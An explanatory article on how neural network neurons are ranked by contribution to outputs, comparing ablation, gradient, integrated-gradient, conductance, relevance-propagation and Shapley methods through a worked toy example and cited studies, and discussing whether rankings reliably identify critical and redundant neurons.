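# Ranking neurons by their contribution to a prediction, and whether critical and redundant neurons can be identified reliably

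## What is a neuron ranking, and what would make it reliable?

A neuron ranking orders the neurons in a trained neural network by how much each one seems to contribute to the network's output. Engineers use rankings to shrink networks by deleting the lowest-ranked neurons. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how trained networks work inside, care more about the top of the ranking, where they hope to find the neurons behind a particular behaviour. Both groups need the order to be right, but neither has a correct ranking to check it against.

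### Networks, neurons and outputs

A network is a stack of layers, each made of simple units called neurons. A neuron multiplies each number it receives from the layer below by a weight, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. The output is the neuron's activation. Training adjusts the weights until the final layer gives good answers.

Meyes, Lu and colleagues (2019), in *Ablation Studies in Artificial Neural Networks*, trained a small network to classify handwritten digits. Its 784 inputs, one for each pixel of a 28-by-28 image, feed a layer of 20 neurons, which feeds a layer of 10, which feeds 10 outputs, one per digit. The two middle layers are called hidden layers. After training, the network correctly classified 94.6% of 10,000 images it had not seen before.

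Bigger image networks use filters. A filter is a small grid of weights that the network slides across the image, producing one number at each position. Since all positions share the same weights, studies usually score the whole filter as a single unit.

Language models read text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and predict the next one. Each layer has an attention part, which carries information between tokens and consists of several heads, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately. Researchers now mostly look for neurons in the feed-forward part. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, defines a neuron as one coordinate of the vector that enters the last weight matrix of that part. Mishra (2026), in *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models*, counts 8,960 such neurons per layer and 250,880 in total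 in a model that is small by current standards. Older studies often use the word more loosely. For Sajjad, Durrani and Dalvi (2021), in *Neuron-level Interpretation of Deep NLP Models*, a neuron is a single dimension of the output of any component, so a layer of BERT, a language model from 2018, has 768 neurons. Results about one kind of neuron may not apply to the other.

The last layer gives every possible answer a raw score, its logit, and a function called softmax turns the logits into probabilities. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the right answer, averaged over many cases. Perplexity is *e* raised to the average loss. A model that always divided its probability evenly among 20 tokens, including the right one, would have a perplexity of 20.

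Which of two rankings looks better may depend on whether the damage is measured by loss or by accuracy. Mishra removed attention heads from a 7-billion-parameter model according to two rankings. One ranking left accuracy on school mathematics problems 20.5 points lower than the other did, but left the loss on the reasoning text slightly better. With only three runs, the size of the accuracy gap is very uncertain (the 95% interval includes zero).

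### Removing neurons and scoring them

Ablation means replacing a neuron's activation with another value and measuring how the output changes. The new value may be zero, the neuron's average activation, or its activation on a different input. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers damage brain tissue and observe which abilities are impaired.

Meyes and colleagues ablated the 20 neurons in their network's first hidden layer one at a time. Removing neuron 12 lowered accuracy by 44.5 points, and the network could no longer recognize most ones, fours, sevens and nines. Accuracy fell by 11.6 points without neuron 19, with by far the largest drop on ones, and by only 1.4 points without neuron 6. Removing neuron 3 lowered overall accuracy by 25.4 points but raised accuracy on fives by 5.7 points.

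These drops are importance scores, numbers meant to measure how much a neuron contributes to the output, and sorting the neurons by them gives a ranking. They are the most direct scores available, but they require a fresh pass through the test data for every neuron. That is trivial for 20 neurons and slow for 250,880, so most methods estimate the effect instead. Removing neurons one at a time also wouldn't settle which *group* of neurons matters most. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, point out that the 768 neurons of a BERT layer allow 768! orderings, a number nearly 1,900 digits long. Even finding the most informative subset of a given size is NP-hard, which means that no known algorithm stays manageably fast as the network grows, so every practical ranking is an approximation.

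A neuron's score also depends on whether it is computed for one input, one class of inputs or a whole dataset, so the same neuron can rank high in one list and low in another. Neuron 19, for example, matters a great deal for recognizing the digit 1 and much less for recognizing digits in general.

Scores of this kind are older than the interest in interpretability. In the late 1980s Mozer and Smolensky, in *Skeletonization*, defined a unit's relevance as the network's error without it minus the error with it, estimated that difference from a derivative, and removed the least relevant units one by one. They wanted to understand networks as well as trim them, and their abstract contains the phrases "most critical to performance" and "redundant information". Le Cun, Denker and Solla, in *Optimal Brain Damage*, applied the same approach to single weights. They estimated how much the error would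 rise without each weight, deleted the weights with the lowest estimates, and retrained the network. In a digit-reading network with 2,578 adjustable parameters, their predictions of the error were good until about 30% of the parameters had been deleted, and with retraining the network performed almost as well as before with 60% deleted. Hassibi and Stork (1992), in *Second order derivatives for network pruning*, objected that both this method and the cruder one of deleting the smallest weights "often remove the wrong weights". Interpretability researchers later adopted the procedure. For example, Dalvi, Durrani and colleagues (2018), in *What Is One Grain of Sand in the Desert?*, ranked the neurons of translation and language models to learn which ones carry grammatical properties. Such experiments resemble pruning experiments but have a different motive, a distinction that *Detection Transformers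 Under the Knife* (2025) also makes.

### Two claims in one list

Calling the top-ranked neurons critical and the bottom-ranked ones redundant implies both that the network cannot work without the top group and that it can work without the bottom group. The conclusion of *Neuron ranking* (2019), a paper on image networks, does not separate these claims when it describes a slimmer network "where the significant nodes remain and unimportant nodes are discarded". But the second claim can be true when the first is false. A network with plenty of spare capacity might lose the bottom half of its neurons without harm and still contain no single neuron that it needs.

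Dalvi and colleagues tested whether removing top-ranked neurons hurts performance more than removing bottom-ranked ones. This is a sensible minimum, but it is weaker than showing that the top neurons are critical or that the bottom ones are redundant. If removing the top neurons lowered accuracy by five points and removing the bottom ones lowered it by three, the ranking would pass the test even though both labels would be wrong.

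What it means to call a neuron critical or redundant also depends on whether neurons are removed one at a time or together. When one pair of neurons was removed from the digit network of Meyes and colleagues, it misclassified more than half of the sixes, though it had classified those same images correctly with either neuron removed alone. For those images, each neuron is redundant only while the other remains in place.

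"Contribute" can also mean several things. A neuron *encodes* a property if one can read the property off its activation, for example with a probe, a small classifier trained to do this. Sajjad and colleagues caution that finding such neurons does not by itself show that they matter to the model's performance. The output is *sensitive* to a neuron if a small change in the neuron's activation changes the output. A derivative measures this, but it may not predict the effect of setting the activation to zero. A neuron or set of neurons is *necessary* if the behaviour fails without it. A neuron may also belong to a *sufficient* set, which preserves the behaviour when the other neurons under test are removed.

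To put numbers on "fails" and "preserves", studies of language models often use the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which compares the model's probabilities before and after an ablation:

KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) · log( p(x) / q(x) )

Here p(x) is the original probability of token x, q(x) is its probability after the ablation, and the sum runs over all tokens. The divergence is zero if no probability has changed, and it has no upper limit. If a model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the ablation changes both to 0.5, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms).

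Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, call a group of neurons necessary on a given prompt if removing it produces a divergence of at least 0.7, and sufficient if keeping it, while removing the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers, produces at most 0.2. They also check that those layers matter to the prediction, because otherwise any group would count as sufficient. In Llama-3.1-8B they found six neurons, spread over six layers, that make the model favour words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99. Keeping them, plus four neurons that are important on a large share of all prompts, and removing the rest of the 86,016 feed-forward neurons in those layers gave 0.053. The group is therefore necessary and, within those layers, sufficient. The six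 neurons are critical only as a set, since removing any one of them does almost no damage.

A set can also be sufficient without being necessary. *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT* (2026) examines probes that use BERT's activations to distinguish machine-written text from human writing. Sets of 53 to 92 neurons carried enough information to do this. But for text from five of the six generators studied, replacing those neurons' activations with their averages barely hurt a probe that reads all 9,216 neurons, because thousands of others carried overlapping information. The study measured probe accuracy rather than BERT's own output, so its results concern what the neurons encode.

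### Four tests of reliability

For the labels critical and redundant to be safe, a ranking should pass four tests:

1. Its scores predict what happens on removal. High-scoring neurons do damage when they go, and low-scoring ones do not.
2. The order holds on other inputs and other samples of data from the same task.
3. The order holds under other reasonable ways of scoring and removing neurons.
4. The top of the list is *the* set of neurons that produces the behaviour, and not one of many sets that would serve equally well.

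A ranking can pass one test of reliability and fail another. Sorting neurons by serial number gives the same order for every input, but that order is useless because it doesn't measure contribution. A score might also accurately predict the effect of removing each neuron alone without revealing that a quite different group could do the same work. Yavuz raises this last problem about published demonstrations in which removing a group of neurons changes a model's answer, asking how much of the group was necessary and whether other neurons could have done the same. One can test all 4,096 subsets of a 12-neuron group, but not every subset of the neurons in a whole network.

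The closest published protocol to these tests is in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026). It examines neurons that a sparse probe has selected as signs that a language model is making things up. It checks whether each selected neuron has close correlates outside the set, whether the same neurons return after resampling the data, whether a different type of probe agrees, and whether different datasets yield the same set. It also checks whether silencing the set has more effect than silencing random neurons from the same layers. On general trivia questions, silencing nine such neurons in the model Gemma 3 4B lowered accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%, while silencing random neurons lowered it to 48.2%, so the effect is real but small. Across three datasets, 19 of the 22 selected neurons had a strong correlate outside the selected set, so the probe could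 easily have picked others.

### Measuring agreement between rankings

Tests 2 and 3 require a way to say how alike two rankings are. Spearman's rank correlation compares the complete orderings. If n neurons appear in both lists and d is the difference between a neuron's two positions, then, in the absence of ties,

ρ = 1 − 6 Σd² / ( n(n² − 1) )

The rank correlation is 1 for identical orders, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for exact reversal. Mishra used it to check whether scores from two halves of the data agree. For single feed-forward neurons the correlation was 0.059, close to no agreement. For groups of 100 neurons, with each group ablated and scored as a unit, it was 0.781.

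Spearman's measure depends on the rank of every neuron, and in a network with a quarter of a million neurons, nearly all of them are far from the top. Two rankings could share their whole top hundred and still have a correlation near zero. Studies of critical neurons therefore often report top-k overlap, the fraction of the k highest-ranked neurons that two rankings have in common.

The overlap between sets of top-ranked neurons means little unless we know how much to expect by chance. Two random sets of 100 neurons out of 768 share about 13 on average, because each neuron in the first set has a 100 in 768 chance of being in the second. Three such sets have, on average, only about 1.7 neurons common to all three. Antverg and Belinkov calculated these baselines to evaluate rankings of neurons for grammatical properties in a multilingual version of BERT. With one scoring method, the top 100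 neurons for grammatical number in Spanish and the top 100 in French had 70 in common, far more than the 13 or so expected by chance.

The Jaccard index also compares two sets, but it divides the number of shared members by the number of distinct members across both. It gives lower figures than top-k overlap for the same agreement. If two sets of 100 neurons share 70, the index is 70/130, or 0.54, and if they share the 13 expected by chance, it is 0.07. In a typical use, *RACE* (2026) compares the top 1% of feed-forward neurons scored on a sample of programming examples with the top 1% scored on all 378. The index rose from 0.58 with 10 examples to 0.82 with 100. The smaller samples were part of the full set, which raises the agreement somewhat.

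In a large network, the overlap expected by chance between two small sets of neurons is close to zero, so significance tests are easy to pass. Cavus and colleagues selected 10 neurons using trivia questions and 8 using biomedical questions, out of 348,160, and found 4 in both sets. Random selection would give an average overlap of about 0.0002 neurons, and the probability of an overlap of at least 4 would be about 2 in 10¹⁷. Yet the Jaccard index is only 0.29, because 10 of the 14 distinct neurons are in only one set.

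## How is a neuron's contribution calculated?

A ranking needs one number per neuron. The methods that supply it differ in cost and in how they share credit among neurons that can replace one another. A toy network with three neurons shows both differences. Its output is

f(a, b, c) = min(1, a + b) + 0.3c

where a, b and c are the neurons' activations. Suppose that on some input all three equal 1. The output is then 1 + 0.3 = 1.3. The first term stops growing once a and b add up to 1, so either neuron can supply all of it alone. Neuron c contributes less, but no other neuron can replace it.

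*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) uses a capped sum of this kind to show where common scores go wrong. ReLU, a function used in many neurons, leaves positive numbers unchanged and turns negative ones into zero. A network can therefore easily compute the capped sum min(1, a + b) as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b).

### Removing one neuron at a time

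The single-neuron ablation effect is the output with neuron i in place minus the output without it:

Δᵢ = f(h) − f(h with hᵢ = 0)

Here h is the list of all activations and hᵢ is the activation of neuron i. The example uses zero as the replacement value. Removing a leaves an output of min(1, 0 + 1) + 0.3 = 1.3, so a scores 0, and so does b. Removing c leaves 1.0, so c scores 0.3. If f is a loss, the two terms swap places so that a positive score still marks a helpful neuron.

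For each input, the calculation takes one forward pass through the intact network and one more for each neuron. With n neurons and p inputs, that is about np passes, which led Mozer and Smolensky to look for an approximation. *Pruning Convolutional Neural Networks for Resource Efficient Inference* (Molchanov, Tyree and colleagues, 2016) calls the exhaustive version the "oracle". The paper's image network, VGG-16, has 4,224 feature maps (the grids of numbers that its filters produce), so one oracle ranking takes 4,224 runs through the data.

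Ablation assumes nothing about the function the network computes, but each score holds only while all the other neurons stay in place. The three scores above add up to 0.3, although removing all three neurons changes the output by 1.3. Anyone who deletes several of the lowest-ranked neurons is assuming that their separate effects add up. This assumption fails for a and b, because removing either one alone doesn't change the output, while removing both changes it by 1.0.

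Recalculating the scores after every removal avoids this problem, because b's score rises from 0 to 1 once a is removed. In their 2016 experiments, Molchanov and colleagues removed one feature map, trained the network a little more, and then scored the remaining maps again. In *Importance Estimation for Neural Network Pruning* (2019), Molchanov, Mallya and colleagues usually removed about 2% of the original filters per round, after observing that a filter's contribution changes during pruning. For a single layer of 16 filters, they also tried removing every possible combination. When only a few filters were removed, the best combination was not significantly better than repeatedly removing the filter whose removal did the least harm.

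### Estimating the effect from a gradient

The derivative ∂f/∂hᵢ tells how fast the output changes when neuron i's activation changes slightly. Extending that slope in a straight line down to zero gives an estimate of the output without the neuron:

f(h with hᵢ = 0) ≈ f(h) − hᵢ · ∂f/∂hᵢ

The estimated ablation effect is therefore hᵢ · ∂f/∂hᵢ, or gradient times activation, which is a first-order Taylor approximation. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes derivatives during training, finds the gradients for all neurons in one pass from the output back to the input, so scoring every neuron on a given input takes one forward and one backward pass.

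In the example, a + b = 2 is well past the cap, so a slight change in a or b doesn't change the output, and both derivatives are 0. The derivative for c is 0.3. The scores are therefore 0, 0 and 0.3, the same as for ablation. The two methods must agree on c because the output is a straight line in c, but their agreement on a and b is partly a coincidence. If both activations were 0.8, removing a would lower the output by 0.2, but gradient times activation would still give 0, because the derivative doesn't reflect the slope below the cap.

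The estimate can also be much too high. Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje describe a ReLU that stays at zero until its input passes 10. With an input of 10.1, the output is 0.1, so removing the input can't lower the output by more than 0.1. But the slope at that point is 1, so gradient times activation gives 10.1. The method assumes that the output changes linearly as each neuron goes to zero. Adding up the scores of several neurons also assumes that they don't interact.

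Mozer and Smolensky derived the same formula differently. They imagined multiplying each unit's activation by a gate with a value of 1, and took the derivative of the error with respect to the gate. Setting the gate to 0 removes the unit. Since the gate only scales the activation, this derivative equals the gradient times the activation, apart from the sign convention for errors. Molchanov and colleagues used such gates in 2019 and squared the result.

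The choice of output matters as much as the formula. Mozer and Smolensky trained a small network on a rule with one exception. One hidden unit handled the rule, which they counted as covering 15 of the 16 inputs, and a second handled the exception. When they measured error as the absolute distance from the target, the rule unit scored 1.49 and the exception unit 0.17. With squared error, the rule unit scored lower, at 0.029 compared with 0.033 for the exception unit. The order reversed because the slope of the squared error approaches zero as the output approaches the target, and the exception, which the network had learned last, still had the largest error.

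A neuron that raises every logit by the same amount has no effect on the softmax probabilities. In *Computationally Efficient Measures of Internal Neuron Importance*, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje (2018) therefore scored neurons by their effect on each class's logit minus their average effect across all classes.

### Second-order terms

A better approximation also uses the curvature of the function. If the activations change by amounts δᵢ, the second-order estimate is

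f(h + δ) ≈ f(h) + Σᵢ gᵢδᵢ + ½ Σᵢ Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ

where gᵢ is the first derivative for neuron i and H, the Hessian, is the table of all second derivatives. An entry Hᵢᵢ on the diagonal shows how the slope for neuron i bends as i itself changes. An entry Hᵢⱼ off the diagonal shows how the slope for i changes when j changes, so it captures an interaction.

Suppose the output is a × b, with a and b both equal to 1. Removing either one lowers the output by 1, and so does removing both. The first-order terms predict a drop of 2 for the pair. The off-diagonal terms reduce this estimate by 1, which makes it exact.

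Optimal Brain Damage uses only the diagonal. Le Cun and colleagues scored a weight u_k by

s_k = ½ H_kk u_k²

where H now contains second derivatives of the loss. They left out the first-order term because training should have brought the loss to a minimum, where the slope is zero. They left out the interactions because the full table for their network of about 2,600 parameters had some 6.5 million entries. The diagonal alone costs about as much to compute as a gradient. They gave the missing interactions as one reason why their predictions failed once many parameters had gone.

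Molchanov and colleagues found in 2016 that Optimal Brain Damage took 30 times as long as gradient times activation to score the network, but they noted that a more specialized implementation could be only 50% slower.

Hassibi and Stork used the whole Hessian. Sun, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Optimal Brain Apoptosis*, avoid building it. They work through the connections between layers to directly compute the sum Σⱼ Hᵢⱼδᵢδⱼ for each parameter, which includes its interactions with all the others.

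None of this helps with the three-neuron example. Around the point where all activations equal 1, the output is flat in a and b, so every second derivative is zero, including the mixed one for a and b. The estimated effect of removing both is therefore still 0. A Taylor expansion uses only the output's behavior near the current activations, and the corner where the cap begins is further away. The Optimal Brain Damage formula on its own would even give c a score of 0, because it has no first-order term. The formula was designed for a loss at its minimum, and a network's output is generally not at a minimum.

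### Integrated gradients and conductance

Measuring the slope at many points solves the problem of the hidden corner. Integrated gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, introduced for scoring a network's inputs, starts from a baseline such as a black image and moves to the actual input in a straight line. The method averages the slope along the way and multiplies it by the total change. The same formula works for neurons in one layer if they are treated as inputs to the rest of the network:

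IGᵢ = (hᵢ − hᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂hᵢ (h′ + α(h − h′)) dα

Here h′ is the list of baseline activations, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the actual activations.

With a baseline of zero, all three neurons in the example rise together, so a = b = c = α. The slopes for a and b are both 1 in the first half of the path, where 2α is below 1, and 0 afterwards. Each slope averages 0.5, so a and b each score 0.5. The slope for c is 0.3 throughout, so c scores 0.3.

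The scores add up to 1.3, the full difference between the output and the baseline output. This property, called completeness, holds for every network whose output is continuous and has a slope almost everywhere. The sum therefore matches the effect of moving all the neurons to the baseline together, but the scores of a smaller group need not add up to the effect of moving only that group. In the example, the scores of a and c total 0.8, although removing both lowers the output by only 0.3.

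In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a sum over steps. With five equal steps, taking the slope at the end of each, a scores only 0.4, and with 25 steps it scores 0.48. The shortfall from completeness shows that the steps are too coarse. Sundararajan and colleagues use between 20 and 300 gradient calculations, each with a forward and a backward pass. Interactions affect the result only through the combinations of activations that lie on the path.

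The straight line is artificial for hidden neurons. As an image fades in from black, some neurons switch on early and others late. Conductance, which Dhamdhere, Sundararajan and Yan (2018), in *How Important Is a Neuron?*, proposed, moves the *input* in a straight line and lets the hidden neurons follow:

Cond_y = Σᵢ (xᵢ − xᵢ′) · ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (∂y/∂xᵢ) dα

In this formula F is the network's output, y is the hidden neuron's activation, and xᵢ and xᵢ′ are the actual and baseline values of input i. The first derivative measures the neuron's effect on the output, and the second measures the input's effect on the neuron. Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje showed that the sum over inputs collapses, by the chain rule, into something simpler:

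Cond_y = ∫₀¹ (∂F/∂y) · (dy/dα) dα

A simpler version multiplies the neuron's gradient at each step along the path by the change in its activation since the last step, then adds up the products. It uses ordinary gradient calculations, one per step for a whole layer. Dhamdhere and colleagues' original implementation was so slow that they limited one experiment to 100 images.

Conductance keeps the completeness property, so the scores in any single layer that all the information passes through add up to F(x) − F(x′). If a, b and c all follow one input as it rises from 0 to 1, the scores are again 0.5, 0.5 and 0.3.

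But suppose a reaches 1 in the first half of the path and b only starts to rise in the second half. Then a brings the capped term to its limit before b can contribute, and the conductances are 1, 0 and 0.3. All three activations on the actual input are still 1, and a and b have the same role in the formula, so their scores differ only because a switched on first. A neuron whose activation never changes along the path gets a conductance of zero, even if setting its activation to zero would damage the output.

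### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Layer-wise relevance propagation divides up the output itself. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, developed it to show how much each pixel contributes to a classification, but it scores every hidden neuron on the way. The relevance of the output neuron is the output. Each neuron then passes its relevance down to the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each supplied:

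Rⱼ = Σₖ [ hⱼwⱼₖ / Σᵢ hᵢwᵢₖ ] · Rₖ

The weight wⱼₖ connects neuron j to neuron k in the next layer, and the outer sum covers all the neurons that j feeds. Practical versions add a small constant to the denominator to avoid dividing by zero. Since the shares add up to 1, the total relevance is the same in every layer if the rule also accounts for constant terms. Computing the relevance scores takes only one forward and one backward pass.

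Using the rule means assuming that a neuron's output can fairly be divided in proportion to its inputs, even if the neuron has reached a ceiling. In another version of the example, one unit computes min(1, a + b) and passes the result on. The output's relevance is 1.3, of which this unit receives 1 and c receives 0.3. The capped unit's inputs from a and b are equal, so a and b each receive 0.5.

The same function can also be written with a ReLU, as 1 − ReLU(1 − a − b) + 0.3c. When all three activations are 1, the ReLU outputs 0, so it receives no relevance and passes none to a and b. If the constant 1 counts as a contributor, it receives 1.0 of the relevance and c receives 0.3. If the denominator leaves out the constant, as in the formula above, c receives all 1.3.

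The two networks always produce the same output, but their neurons get different scores. Sundararajan and colleagues consider this a defect because they require *implementation invariance*, meaning that networks that compute the same function should get the same scores. Ordinary gradients have this property, and integrated gradients does too because it is computed from them.

*Not Just a Black Box* (2016) helps explain the zeros. It shows that relevance propagation reduces to gradient times input when all activation functions are piecewise linear. The reduction holds for a ReLU, whose output always equals its slope times its input, but not for the capped unit at its ceiling, where the slope is 0 and the output is 1. This is why the first construction gave a and b some credit.

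DeepLIFT, which Shrikumar and colleagues proposed in the paper with the capped sum, also sends scores backwards but works with changes from a reference input. For each neuron, it divides the change in output by the change in input. In the ReLU version of the example, with a reference input of zero, the ReLU's input falls from 1 to −1 and its output falls from 1 to 0. The ratio is a half, so a and b get 0.5 each.

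DeepLIFT needs forward passes for the input and the reference, plus one backward pass. On a digit classifier, Shrikumar, Su and Kundaje measured about 15 seconds for DeepLIFT, 564 seconds for conductance with 10 steps, and 1,083 seconds for conductance with 100 steps. They expected better batching to narrow the gap. DeepLIFT doesn't guarantee implementation invariance, so it can give different scores for two networks that compute the same function.

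### Shapley values

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's reward among the players. *Neuron Shapley* (Ghorbani and Zou, 2020) treats neurons as the players and the network's performance as the reward. In principle, the calculation starts with every neuron ablated and restores them one by one in a random order. A neuron's Shapley value is the average improvement in performance from restoring it, taken over all possible orders.

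Write v(S) for the output when only the neurons in set S are active. For a network of n neurons,

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where the sum runs over every set S that does not contain neuron i, and |S| is the number of neurons in the set. The first bracket is the share of all orderings in which exactly the neurons in S come before i.

Three neurons can be restored in six orders. In three of them, a comes before b, and restoring a raises the output by 1. In the other three, b has already brought the capped term to its limit, so restoring a adds nothing. The average contribution of a is therefore 0.5. The same reasoning gives 0.5 for b, and c adds 0.3 in every order.

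Only this formula satisfies four conditions, which Vahedifar, Ray and Zhang (2026), in *Shapley Neuron Values for Continual Learning*, set out for neurons:

- **Efficiency.** The scores add up to the total performance (strictly, to its difference from the performance with every neuron ablated).
- **Null contribution.** A neuron that never changes the performance, whichever others are active, scores zero.
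- **Symmetry.** Two neurons that always make the same difference get the same score.
- **Linearity.** The scores for a sum of two performance measures are the sums of the separate scores.

The conditions alone determine the scores in the example. Linearity allows min(1, a + b) and 0.3c to be scored separately. Neuron c has no effect on the first part, and a and b have no effect on the second. Efficiency therefore gives c a score of 0.3 and a and b a combined score of 1.0, which symmetry splits into 0.5 each.

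Shapley values average a neuron's effect over every combination of the other neurons, so they don't assume that effects add up. Computing them exactly is impractical for large networks because n neurons form 2ⁿ sets. There are 8 sets in the example, but for the 17,216 filters that Ghorbani and Zou scored in the image network Inception-v3, the number of sets has more than 5,000 digits. Ghorbani and Zou therefore sample random orderings of the filters, each of which takes about n runs through the data.

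Two shortcuts reduce the computation. The first skips a neuron, and counts its contribution as zero, in any sample where the network is already too damaged to function. The second stops sampling a neuron once it is clearly inside or outside the top k. On a network with 2,976 filters, ordinary sampling needed around 100,000 samples per filter. With the second shortcut, most filters needed fewer than 10,000, and the first shortcut gave roughly another tenfold saving.

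The averaging also involves networks in very unnatural states. Sundararajan and colleagues warn that half-replaced inputs may be unlike anything the network saw in training and may give misleading results. Removing a random half of the network's neurons could cause the same problem.

### Why the order reverses

For the input with a = b = c = 1, the methods give these scores:

| Method | a | b | c | Work for one input |
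|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single ablation | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | n + 1 forward passes |
| Gradient times activation | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients from zero | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 20 to 300 gradient calculations |
| Relevance propagation, capped unit | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Relevance propagation, ReLU version with the constant counted | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
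| Shapley value | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 2ⁿ forward passes, or about n per sampled ordering |

Single ablation ranks c first and gives a and b scores of zero, but deleting both a and b on that basis would lower the output from 1.3 to 0.3. Integrated gradients and Shapley values rank c last.

Which order is better depends on how many neurons are removed. If only one is removed, the best choice is a or b, because removing either one alone causes no loss. The Shapley ranking would remove c instead, for a loss of 0.3. If two are removed, the best choice is c and either a or b, for a loss of 0.3. The Shapley ranking gives that pair, while single ablation gives a and b, the worst pair. Single ablation makes the best choice in both cases if the neurons are rescored after each removal. After a is removed, b's score rises to 1, so c is removed next.

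Removing a does damage of 0 when b is present and 1 when b is absent. The Shapley score of 0.5 is the average of these two cases, so it should not be read as the damage that removing a would do.

Integrated gradients and Shapley values agree here only because the two activations are equal. If a were 1 and b were 3, the sum would reach the cap a quarter of the way along the path. Integrated gradients would then give a 0.25 and b 0.75, in proportion to their activations. The Shapley values would still be 0.5 each, because either neuron alone is enough to reach the cap. Sundararajan and colleagues found a similar disagreement for the minimum of two inputs, and conceded that "it seems somewhat subjective to prefer one result over the other".

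Both methods have been proved unique, but the proofs start from different requirements. Sundararajan and colleagues showed that integrated gradients is the only method using a *single path* that always treats symmetric inputs alike. Shapley values average over many paths, so the theorem doesn't exclude them. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) makes the same point about the various proofs for integrated gradients, noting that "each characterization fixes the attribution class and the path in advance". The proofs establish which formula fits a given set of requirements, but not which requirements suit a particular use of the ranking.

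Suppose a and c are still 1 on a second input, but b is 0. The output is again 1.3, but removing a now lowers it to 0.3, so a scores 1.0 under single ablation and is necessary for the capped term. The weights are the same for both inputs, and a was redundant on the first only because b was also active. Integrated gradients and Shapley values also assign 1.0 to a and 0 to b on the second input.

Gradient times activation gives no definite score here because a + b = 1 lies exactly on the corner, where the slope for a is 1 on one side and 0 on the other. Depending on which slope the software uses, a gets the full score or none.

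### From many inputs to one ranking

A ranking for a whole task has to combine such conflicting scores, usually by averaging them. Suppose a and b are both active on a fraction p of the inputs, and only one of them is active on the rest, each equally often. Neuron a's average ablation effect is then (1 − p)/2, which ranks it above c if p is below 0.4 and below c if p is higher. Its average Shapley value is 0.5 for any p. The ablation ranking therefore depends on how often a and b are active together, while the Shapley ranking in this example does not.

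The sign of a score can show whether a neuron supports or opposes an answer. If ablating a neuron lowers the right answer's logit, its ablation effect is positive and the neuron supports that answer. A negative effect means the neuron opposes it. In relevance propagation, Bach and colleagues likewise read positive relevance as evidence for a class and negative relevance as evidence against it. A ReLU's output is never negative, so ranking neurons by activation alone doesn't distinguish those that support the answer from those that oppose it.

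A score can have the wrong sign. Dhamdhere and colleagues criticize internal influence, a measure that averages a neuron's gradient along the path but doesn't multiply it by the change in the neuron's activation. If a hidden neuron falls from 0 to −1 and the network outputs that neuron's value, the output falls by 1. Internal influence gives the neuron +1, while conductance correctly gives it −1.

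Whether to keep the signs depends on the purpose. With signed scores for the loss, a pruning program would start with the neurons whose removal improves performance, because they are at the bottom of the list. Absolute scores put the neurons whose removal changes little at the bottom, and a harmful neuron may rank near the top. Optimal Brain Damage doesn't face this choice because it assumes the network is at a minimum of the loss, where its scores can't be negative. Molchanov and colleagues objected in 2019 that real training doesn't reach such a minimum and that some neurons do increase the loss. They squared the change in loss, which ranks neurons in the same order as its absolute value when there is only one measurement per neuron.

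When effects are averaged over many inputs, removing the sign before averaging rather than after can change the ranking. Suppose one neuron has an effect of +0.4 on half the inputs and −0.4 on the other half, while a second has an effect of +0.1 on all of them. The second neuron ranks higher by average signed effect (0.1 versus 0), but the first ranks higher by average absolute effect (0.4 versus 0.1). Removing the first neuron leaves the *average* output unchanged, as its signed average indicates, but that average hides the large changes on individual inputs.

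This cancellation is a serious problem for gradient scores computed from the loss, because training pushes the average gradient towards zero. Molchanov and colleagues (2016) multiplied gradient by activation for each example, took the absolute value, and then averaged over examples. If the signed values follow a bell curve around zero, their average absolute value is about 0.8 times their standard deviation, so it still distinguishes neurons when the signed average no longer does. Within a feature map, however, they averaged over positions before taking the absolute value, so opposite effects in different parts of an image can still cancel.

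The 2019 method requires the same choice for the weights within a filter. One can add the first-order effects of the weights and square the total, or square each effect and then add. If two weights have effects of +3 and −3, the first rule gives 0 and the second gives 18. The first rule better represents removing both weights at once, but Molchanov and colleagues found that it tracked the true effect very poorly for large groups of weights, because the averaged gradients were close to zero. They used the second rule unless they had added gates.

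Other studies combine scores across inputs differently. *Importance-Driven Deep Learning System Testing* (Gerasimou, Eniser and colleagues, 2020) adds up each neuron's relevance over the training set and keeps the neurons with the highest totals. Mozer and Smolensky's derivatives fluctuated strongly during training, so they used a running average with a weight of 0.8 on the old estimate and 0.2 on the new value. An advantage of averaging signed ablation effects or Shapley values is that the result equals the neuron's score for overall performance, provided that overall performance is the average over inputs. Taking absolute values first breaks this equality.

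Neurons in different layers are also difficult to compare. Suppose one neuron feeds a second, and the second alone produces an output of 1, with a baseline output of 0. Conductance gives each neuron a score of 1, because the scores in each layer must add up to the whole output. The Shapley value gives each 0.5, because it divides the same output across both layers. Conductance also tends to give higher scores to neurons in small layers, because fewer neurons share the total.

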